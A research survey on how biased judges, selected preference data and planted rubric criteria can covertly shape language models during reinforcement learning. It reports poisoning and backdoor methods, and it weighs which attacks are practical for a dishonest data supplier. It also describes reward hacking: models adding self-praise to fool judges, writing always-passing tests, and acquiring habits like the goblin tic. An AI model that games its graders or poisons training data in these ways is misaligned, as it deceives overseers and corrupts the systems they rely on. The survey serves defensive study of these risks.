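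Even the successful version gives the judge more influence than a plain comparison would. Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per example, but the judge also picks which two of the five continuations enter the training set, so it chooses among 20 ordered pairs, or a little over four bits. Subtracting a neutral judge's preferences also matters, because it removes nearly everything the judge would have favored without its hidden preference. A developer looking for good answers would have no reason to do this.

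A dishonest supplier of preference data would have such a reason. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) took comparisons from the public dataset Tulu 2.5 and kept those that agreed with a secretly prompted model. Training on these comparisons made student models sycophantic or misaligned, including students that differed from the model used for selection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same method to four other public datasets, keeping anywhere from the top 5% to all of the pairs that agreed with the hidden prompt.

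The selected data can reveal the preference that the supplier hid. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that best explained a dataset. On number lists from models that they had told to love an animal, 18 of 20 searches returned a prompt that named the animal. The method also recovered descriptions of the hidden trait from the selected comparisons.

### Twin students with different judges

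Magistrali and colleagues trained only one student per condition, so although they asked it 50 questions, they could not measure how much the results would vary between training runs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) repeated each comparison with 8 to 28 pairs of students and used GRPO instead of DPO.

The student models were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, both very small. For each prompt, a student wrote eight lists of invented words or numbers, and a filter kept out the names of the animals. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model, either prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward was the log probability the judge assigned to the list, with no written verdict or rubric.

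Training of this kind changes a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal. Kim and Choi therefore gave each student a twin with the same starting parameters and prompts but a judge that preferred a second animal. They measured a student's preference, B, as the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 test items. After 80 training steps they calculated

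S = ½ × (change in B with judge 1 − change in B with judge 2).

A positive S means that the twins moved apart in the direction of their judges. One comparison, with Llama writing numbers for prompted judges, shows why the twin is necessary. In the first eight pairs, B for sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 on average under the judge that preferred sloths and by 0.77 under the one that preferred lemurs, so S is +0.09. Both groups of students moved away from sloths, and the judge that preferred sloths only slowed this. Without the twin, a developer would have concluded that the judge had made the student like lemurs.

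Kim and Choi combined two students, two ways of biasing the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals, which gave 48 combinations. They excluded two because the starting student produced too few valid lists. They established transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. One more passed at their looser threshold of 10%. All 18 effects were in the direction of the judge's preference, and six came from lists that contained only numbers.

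The effects are small. Kim and Choi's example, S = 0.035, means that the ratio between the two names' probabilities differs by a factor of about 1.07 between the twins. If one twin gave the two animals equal probability, the other would give its judge's animal about 51.7%. Across the 18 cells, the factor ranges from about 1.02 to 1.18. When students from twelve cells answered freely, the chosen animal shifted in two cells, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

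They also split the reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them, then removed the difference. In the two cells they tested, the transfer disappeared, although the students changed as much overall as before. This result is nearly guaranteed, since nothing pushes twins with identical rewards apart in a consistent direction, but it does confirm that the effect came from the judges and not from how the researchers measured it.

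### Four conditions for transfer

Kim and Choi use the advantages that GRPO assigns to estimate how one training step changes a student's preference:

change in B ≈ learning rate × (A₁k₁ + A₂k₂ + …).

A is the advantage of a list. The factor k measures how closely an increase in that list's probability is tied to a preference for the first animal. A list of meaningless syllables can have a positive k because the same parameters help produce both the syllables and the animal's name.

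Kim and Choi derive four stages from this formula, and transfer can fail at any of them. In the stage they call emission, the judge's preference has to affect its scores, which happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and under each animal prompt they also slightly favored either larger or smaller numbers.

Absorption requires the favored lists to have a positive k, which depends on the student as well as the judge. In some cells the match was negative from the start. Transfer, the third stage, requires the small pushes to add up over 80 steps, while the student changes and k changes with it. The fourth stage, behavior, requires the shifted preference to reach the words the student would use in an answer. Some students became more likely to produce one form of the animal's name, but not the form they usually used to begin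 an answer.

Kim and Choi compared three versions of the judge's prompt in six cells. Transfer occurred in five cells when the prompt said the judge loved the animal, in three when it said the judge hated it, and in two when it said only that the judge had read about it. Much of what passes to the student therefore seems to come from the mention of the animal rather than from a liking for it.

Absorption also explains why the choice of judge matters so much. When Kim and Choi replaced each judge with one based on the other small model, the preference still showed in the scores in 45 of 46 cells, but they established transfer in none. They also tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both model families on eight cells where transfer had worked, and none of the 16 combinations reached the threshold. These judges favored different lists from the student's own judge, with a correlation never above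 0.12. The tests could have missed a weak effect, but a larger judge from the student's own family did no better than an unrelated one.

### Judges told to love rudeness

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer would care about more. They told one judge in its prompt that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the twin's judge that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only syllables or numbers. The tests measured how each student described its own manner. Three traits, two students and two kinds of list made twelve combinations, each with 40 pairs.

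After 80 steps, six cells showed established transfer. In four of them, the student moved toward its judge's trait. The largest effect was for Qwen with a judge that favored harshness, where the gap between twins was 0.95 times its standard deviation across pairs. In the other two cells, both with Qwen writing numbers, the student moved away from the trait. Students whose judges favored rudeness described themselves as more polite than their twins did, and students with persuasive judges described themselves as more neutral.

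Kim and Choi attribute these reversals to the third stage, because both students started in the expected direction and reversed as training changed them. In other tests of the same students, the choices between the two descriptions shifted by at most one percentage point. Developers would not want any unintended shift toward harshness. An attacker would find the method hard to use, because secretly asking for rudeness might produce a slightly more polite model.

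Kim and Choi present their result as applying to "standard GRPO with an LLM judge", which is too broad for rubric training. A log-probability differs slightly for almost every list, so it can reflect even a faint preference. Replacing the eight scores with their ranks did not noticeably weaken the transfer, so the order of the attempts is enough. But a rubric judge answers yes or no for each criterion and often gives several attempts the same total. The animal preference accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect on the students, and a preference that faint would change the reward only when a verdict was close. The judge that had to name its choice also failed to transfer its preference, so subliminal transfer through written verdicts is unproven and probably weak.

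### Twelve verdicts out of 750

A hidden preference can also concern something that the policy can recognize in the question, in which case it is not subliminal. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this with 814 training runs on policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters, basing rewards on whether the judge accepted an answer.

The policies learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges came from several developers and had no answer key. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B with a strict threshold, rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training with this judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had known before, although none of the test questions had appeared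 in training. It still named present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

This bias arose unintentionally, but Yue and Vance also produced it on purpose. They copied a judge's verdicts on 750 training questions, at a more lenient threshold, and edited only the twelve about former capitals. Llama refused 5% of the test questions about former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Its overall rate of "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%, so a developer tracking that rate would have seen little change.

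When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect appeared on new questions. A preference for longer answers, however, spread to new questions in all eight runs that tested it. A compromised judge can therefore teach a general habit if its bias, unlike isolated mistakes, follows a pattern that the policy can detect in the question or in its own answer.

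Using several judges did not help, because they tended to reject the same answers. A majority vote of five still removed between 85% and 95% of the known former capitals. But if only one judge had a deliberate bias, the other four would usually outvote it.

### Which attacks are practical

A judge with a bias against one subject is the most practical of these threats. It works with yes-or-no verdicts, across model families, and through a small share of the training questions. A supplier would not need to know the customer's rubrics, only that some of the questions would involve the subject. The evidence so far covers only refusals and response length. In Yue and Vance's experiment, the policy was already learning to say "I don't know", and the verdicts only affected which questions it said this to. Making a model silent about a competitor's product might work the same way. Making it recommend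 a product would require the policy to find and repeat a more specific behavior.

A judge's written explanations may not reveal a hidden preference. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judge models from several developers changed some verdicts when the prompt included irrelevant cues about an answer's source or date, but their explanations often didn't mention those cues.

A trigger in the judge is more useful for cheating on a public ranking than for influencing another developer's policy. A company can put the trigger in every answer its own model gives. Someone trying to influence another developer's policy doesn't control its answers, so they need a trigger that the policy already produces.

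Subliminal transfer is most practical through selected preference data, because the supplier can use real comparisons and does not need a judge based on the customer's model. Transfer through a judge's scores is much harder for an attacker, because the customer would have to use log-probabilities as the reward and a copy of its own model as the judge. Even then, the attacker could not reliably predict the direction of the transfer.

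Someone who can change the policy's own training data may not need to corrupt a judge. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes planting a backdoor by adding training prompts while a program computes the rewards. Lai and colleagues showed with the outside server that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a planted behavior that earns more reward. In an image generator, however, Duan and colleagues saw a planted habit fade during clean training.

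## Unintended habits traced to graders in real training runs

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually chose a bias and built it into the grader used to train a small model. Developers have also published accounts of habits that no one chose but that appeared in their own models. These accounts have few controls and often omit numbers that an outsider would want. But some involve large commercial models, several rewards at once, and data that passes from one generation of models to the next, all of which the experiments lack.

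### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026). After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI's staff began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so both words may still have been rare. The staff did not find the increase especially alarming.

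A few months later, the habit was more obvious in GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that it was concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy's system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) described a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

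A prompt that asks for playful language explains part of this difference, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in training. One of them, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to responses that mentioned these creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI found the reward with the help of Codex, its coding agent. Codex took responses the model had written during reinforcement learning and compared the scores each reward gave to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores it gave to other responses to the same task. Comparing within a task kept the topic from skewing the results, since a question about a fantasy game naturally brings up goblins. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately. It favored the responses with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

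Algorithms such as GRPO also compare attempts at the same task, so this method roughly measures how hard training pushed the model toward the word. It does not show that the reward favored the word itself, because responses that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward existed to encourage playfulness. The habit can form either way, just as Qwen3-8B learned to mention a printer brand that appeared alongside correct answers. If the word only accompanies playfulness, another reward for playfulness could bring the habit back after a repair. Scoring the same response with and without the word would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

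The post also omits the size of the score differences and the number of datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would favor them in about half of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the words, and chance alone would produce at least 16 about once in 75 tries. That would be only moderate evidence if Codex compared many rewards, but 76.2% of several hundred datasets would be very strong evidence. OpenAI does not specify whether the reward came from a judge with written criteria or another kind of model.

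### From one personality to the others

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model trained with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the creature words during training and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. The company concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model. It has not reported retraining a model without the reward, which would test this directly.

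Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied when a habit learned under one system prompt spreads to others. They fine-tuned small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using a different system prompt for each model. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. After training with a playful-mentor prompt, which closely resembles Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than with other prompts. Across four habits and 15 prompts, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its usual one. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama.

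On this evidence, the goblins should have stayed largely within Nerdy. The order of training may explain why they did not. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt and then trained it again with another prompt, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so an earlier round may have made it easier for the habit to spread beyond Nerdy.

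Reinforcement learning may also spread habits more widely than fine-tuning on examples. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader that accepted the model's own tests. The model learned to cheat by writing a test that always passed. It cheated in 49.8% of responses with the training prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that prohibited cheating.

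Penalizing changes in the model's behavior under its default prompt confined the goblin habit. Llama's rate with other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while its rate with the training prompt rose slightly. The same penalty made deliberately planted backdoors less likely to appear without their trigger, so it could also help someone conceal a habit. However, the penalty is part of the training algorithm, which someone who can only edit a rubric does not control. If that person planted a criterion for one personality, the habit might spread to others, and more people might then notice it.

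### Five months and three models

The creature words could also reach new models because developers often fine-tune a model on responses that an earlier one wrote. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The next model can learn a habit from such data even if the developer has removed the reward that started it.

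OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI had published with the Codex software. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* suggests that OpenAI published its explanation because so many people were talking about the goblins.

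OpenAI does not date the reward comparison, but it came after the release of GPT-5.4 and before April 29. The diagnosis therefore came roughly four to six months after the first clear sign, and during that time the habit appeared in at least three released models. Staff saw little cause for alarm in November, which explains part of the delay. Still, the case is good evidence that a reward meant for a small share of conversations can change a deployed model for months before its developer knows why.

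### Responses that vouch for themselves

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) used rubric rewards to train Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. In early experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave it undeserved credit for them. The reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a remark that led the judge to pass one doubtful criterion could raise the reward from 0 to 1.

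A remark that convinces the judge can turn several failures into passes. This may explain why self-praise appeared early at Meta but took more than 450 steps in CHERRL, where Wang, Hao and colleagues added a fixed bonus for it. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

He and colleagues added two criteria to the rubric for every prompt. One required the response to be free of odd additions such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other required its last sentence to be complete. They report that this solved the problem. When they removed the two criteria, the model again produced such additions or overlong responses. They also trained the judge on human verdicts, which made it harder to mislead. They give examples of the habit but do not measure how often it occurred.

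Wang, Shi and colleagues measured a similar habit in the run on science questions where many groups of attempts had tied at full marks. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's responses for references to the rubric or assurances about their own correctness, length or structure. One response described a physics derivation without giving it and stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained model's response to the same question contained formulas and received 0.648.

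The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The average score for all responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged ones lost about 0.57 each. The added instruction therefore removed more than half of the flagged responses' reward, although the rubric and the judge's parameters stayed the same.

The model's habits before reinforcement learning also influenced which of the judge's weaknesses it learned to exploit. Wang, Shi and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. Some of those answers may have contained claims of compliance, which the judge then rewarded. When the researchers prepared the model with a method in which it never copied complete answers, the search flagged only 1.7% of responses after the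 same number of steps. In another run, they left out the instruction to maximize the score, and the trained model learned to write outlines of answers instead.

Some of the resulting habits make no sense to a reader. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes models that trained on their own verification scores and began inserting stray non-English tokens into stories. In its example, a string of symbols appears where a newspaper's name would fit. A rubric writer would be unlikely to include a criterion against this before seeing it happen.

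### Changing a habit on purpose

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model learned to flatter users and praise its own responses during training. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. In the first stages, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in responses with unusually high rewards, then wrote a check for responses that opened by praising the user's question or that praised themselves. In later stages, any response that did either received a reward of zero. According to the team, this prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training.

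To make these repairs, developers openly added the same requirement to many prompts to change one behavior. This is much of what someone planting a criterion would do in secret, though stopping a frequent habit is easier than starting a rare one. Meta's experience is the most informative, because the habit returned when the researchers removed the two criteria.

Huang and colleagues also used rubrics to give their model a new style. One rubric rewards a plain, restrained narrative voice and penalizes anything that sounds artificial. Training with the full set of rubrics on about 5,000 examples raised the model's average score by 5.2 points across seven benchmarks, most of which test writing, emotional understanding or instruction following. Its averages on reasoning and general benchmarks changed by less than one point. This shows that a developer can train a model to have a chosen broad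 style without much effect on the scores people usually check.

A trained model can still pick up behavior that its rubric did not specify. When asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original Qwen model replied that it had no such moments and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as its own memory. The team presents this answer as an example of the desired style, so they may not have objected to it, but the printed rubric contains no instruction to claim a human past. Similarly, the designers of OpenAI's Nerdy reward wanted playfulness and also got references to goblins. None of these developers tried to instill a narrow preference, such as one for a particular company's products, so these cases do not show that someone could deliberately produce such a habit by planting a criterion.

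### Which habits people notice

People noticed the goblins because the word is strange and easy to count. They had noticed a more harmful habit even faster the year before. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users, encourage impulsive actions and feed their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward came from users, not a judge, and OpenAI did not isolate its effect. But the case suggests that a developer can change a model's character by adding one reward and shifting the balance among the others.

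Before the update's release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company trusted the favorable results and went ahead. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

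Users can thus expose a consequential habit within days, at least when it affects the tone of everyday conversation. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, far more people than any test could include. This makes it harder to plant a behavior in a popular model.

A habit that looks reasonable in each conversation is harder to detect. If a model recommended one company's drug slightly more often than equally good alternatives, no single user could see the pattern, and only people who asked about that condition would encounter it. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins because a researcher had noticed the word and asked for a check. An investigator would likewise need to suspect the drug before checking for favoritism. Published cases cannot show how often such habits escape notice, because developers write only about the ones they have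 found.

The nearest example of a less noticeable and more consequential habit is one that a developer predicted. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) prints the rubrics that helped to train Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Two of the rules, much like the check at Ant Group, forbid opening compliments and statements about why the response is good. Neither rule mentions hedging, but the developers warn that their rubrics also penalize it and favor a single, decisive answer, so the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. They give no figures for how often this happens. A user who does not already know the answer would have trouble recognizing the problem, since an overconfident answer can look the same as a justified one.

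## Why reading a rubric does not show what it rewards

Kimi K2's developers built its whole grader, so they could think through side effects such as overconfidence. A reviewer who has only the rubric's text must infer from each sentence what the judge will reward and what the policy will learn from that reward. Both inferences are often wrong, even when nobody has tampered with the rubric.

### Credit for requirements that a response does not meet

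A judge may give credit for a criterion that the response fails, and a policy can learn to exploit this, as Mahmoud and colleagues found. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test questions in its subject. The training judge and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers with identical rubrics. The researchers define

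exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria.

A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not 25 steps earlier. Suppose the judge begins to credit three criteria in the bicarbonate rubric: the formula (weight 5), the reason for a partial correction (4) and the steps of the calculation (3). If all three panel models mark only the reason as missing, the exploitation rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%.

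| Training judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The problem with the weak judge also showed up on HealthBench, an outside test. The medical policy trained with that judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

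The panel makes mistakes too. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training judge did just as well, so some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's errors rather than the judge's. The weak judge scored only about five points lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science, yet in training it gave roughly seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong judge. A test on fixed answers understates the damage a lenient judge can do, because a policy in training learns to produce more of the answers the judge wrongly credits.

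Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 incorrect credits and a smaller model sort the explanations. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a compound requirement, such as several examples when the criterion required at least three items, each with an explanation. In 35%, it treated the response as stating something it had not, such as the required explanation of why a recommendation was necessary. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a response that was on the right topic but never made the specific claim required. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges.

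These errors matter to a reviewer because the stricter part of a criterion may have no effect. A criterion that requires a recommendation and a careful justification may in practice reward the recommendation alone. The policy could then learn to make careless recommendations, even though the reviewer expects the justification requirement to prevent them.

The judge prompt can also change what ordinary words in a rubric mean. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges that when a criterion introduces examples with "such as" or "including", a response need not contain all of them. So a response that mentions only sodium overload would satisfy a criterion about "the dangers of treatment, including overcorrection and sodium overload." Someone reading the rubric without the judge prompt would probably think the response had to mention both dangers.

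If a judge is weak enough, its verdict may depend less on the response than a reader assumes. Bagaria and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seldom changed its verdict when they reversed a criterion. They also trained a classifier on the text of the criteria, without the responses, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the reversals, because the result could partly reflect that some criteria are harder to meet.

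### Faults that no criterion mentions

A judge that follows every criterion exactly can still reward a bad response. In an example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response earns full marks.

The same problem probably explains the panel's conflicting judgments of the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred that policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for concision.

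To look for a cause in the rubrics, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a kind of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the content is true or whether the response avoids a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of "contain something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A reader could approve each criterion without foreseeing that together they would nearly triple the length of the answers.

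The "rubric-free" grading still used some criteria. Its prompt named five qualities, including concision, and told the judges that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer, so a long-winded policy was bound to score lower. The loss of factual correctness, which all three judges reported, is harder to explain by the prompt. The researchers did not retrain a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so the lopsided weights are a likely but unproven cause.

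Sharma, Kenstler and Liu tested the same weakness in *RubricRobustness* by damaging answers on purpose. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences or added irrelevant ones, then had the graders of HealthBench and of WildBench, a test with general questions, score the results. Scores fell steeply when they reversed meanings. When they added irrelevant sentences, they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter. The criteria cover what a good answer contains, and the added sentences didn't remove any of that content.

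A dishonest editor can also exploit what a rubric leaves out by deleting a line, which leaves no suspicious text behind. For example, the last line of the bicarbonate rubric deducts a point for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection. Deleting it would raise the advantage of Attempt 3, which omits the risk, from +0.51 to +0.63. The five remaining lines are all medically sound, and a reviewer would need to know the subject well to notice what is missing. However, deletion only removes a penalty and cannot teach a specific new habit, and anyone who kept an earlier copy could find the change in seconds.

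### Equivalent wordings, different verdicts

A reviewer who compares two versions of a criterion will usually approve a change that seems to preserve its meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges treat such versions alike. They took established judge prompts and had a language model reword each one four ways. For example, one rewording changed the criterion that a response be "understandable" to "clear and easy to comprehend." Five judge models then graded the same material with all five versions of each prompt.

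The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the judges graded with an unchanged prompt five times, they agreed with themselves at 0.89. Across the rewordings, agreement fell to 0.40 on average according to the paper's main table, and to 0.24 according to its text. Ten people who graded with the same varied instructions reached 0.80.

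Some of the drop may reflect real differences in meaning between the prompts, since annotators rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. Consistency also depended on the kind of question. Judges were fairly consistent (0.69) when they checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, but much less so (0.26 to 0.39) on yes-or-no questions about the quality of a dialogue. Many rubric criteria are also yes-or-no questions and call for similar judgments, about clarity or tone.

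Even the numbers on a rating scale can influence the result. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, but left the descriptions unchanged. They then subtracted the reversed ratings from 6 to convert them back. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same rating on both scales, apart from the usual variation between repeated gradings. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4o-mini repeated its own rating 90% of the time with the normal scale but matched it only 65% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement fell by more than the researchers' threshold of two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations.

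The newer model's smaller loss suggests that better judges reduce this problem. Simpler rubrics may also help. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that reordering or rewording a rubric shifted scores more for methods that rely directly on its text, and that the differences between methods were smaller when the rubric was short and clear.

Most of this instability is probably noise, which would slow training without teaching the policy any particular behavior. But someone could use it to plant a behavior by trying several equivalent-looking wordings on the judge and submitting the one whose verdicts happen to favor that behavior.

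### Disagreement about what a principle requires

Sometimes a rubric's text has no single meaning, so judges can apply it differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. Each model judged whether 5,000 responses complied. Any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and the kappa for all three was 0.42. Claude judged 48% of the responses non-compliant, while the other two each judged about 36% non-compliant.

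In one case, the judge models o3 and Claude disagreed about a response that gave a parent a detailed homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 judged that the response complied with the document because nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude judged that the deliberate omission broke the requirement to be factually accurate. Both readings are defensible, and a person auditing the document could not have told from the word "accuracy" which one a judge would adopt. The researchers checked such cases and attributed most of them to differing interpretations, not mistakes. However, they had built their scenarios to force a choice between competing values, so judges probably disagree less often on everyday requests.

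Even a single model can disagree with itself when it applies the same principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had six models apply short written principles to pairs of responses. Different models voted for the same response 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time. They also point out that a list of principles does not settle what to do when the principles conflict. A judge that read the whole list and chose a winner agreed with a simple majority vote over the separate principles in just 73% of cases. This affects any grader that asks the judge for one overall rating, including the best-performing variant in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. People reviewing such a grader can read all the criteria and weights and still not know how the judge trades one criterion against another.

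Clearer writing partly helps, but more detail does not remove the hard cases. Clifford and colleagues raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78% by filtering and rewriting the principles. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that three leading models still had 191 disagreements when given long definitions of harmful content. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, tended to react to harmful keywords and skip the exceptions that followed them. An exception at the end of a criterion may therefore reassure a human reader but have little effect on a smaller judge model.

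Judges can also agree with one another without reading a rubric as people do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found the clauses on which five recent judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them. On news summaries, the rewrites clearly increased the judges' agreement with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench's medical criteria, the rewrites did not improve either kind of agreement. A reviewer who uses a panel of models to check what a criterion means may learn only that the models interpret it the same way.

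### A million criteria

Reading every criterion closely, as the reviewer has done so far, is hardly possible for a real training set. For *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) generated 101,847 rubrics from web documents, with 1,108,163 criteria in total, and trained a small model on them. At ten seconds per criterion, a person would need about 3,100 hours to read the set, or a year and a half of full-time work. A Google model wrote the rubrics and an Anthropic model checked their quality, but a slanted criterion could pass all of the checks. They covered whether each criterion was well formed, whether the rubric addressed the main points of the question, and whether the weights were valid and varied.

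The alternative is to read a random sample. If a share p of the rubrics contains a planted criterion, the chance that a sample of n rubrics includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 0.5% of the rubrics are tainted, which would be about 509 in the ARES set. A reviewer who reads 200 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one tainted rubric, but may not recognize the planted criterion. If the reviewer recognizes only one in five, p effectively falls from 0.005 to 0.001, and the chance of recognizing at least one drops to 18%. The table extends the calculation, using ARES's average of about 11 criteria per rubric and ten seconds per criterion.

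| Rubrics read | Reading time | Chance of a find if the reader recognizes all | Chance if the reader recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 hours | 63% | 18% |
| 600 | 18 hours | 95% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 91 hours | more than 99.9% | 95% |

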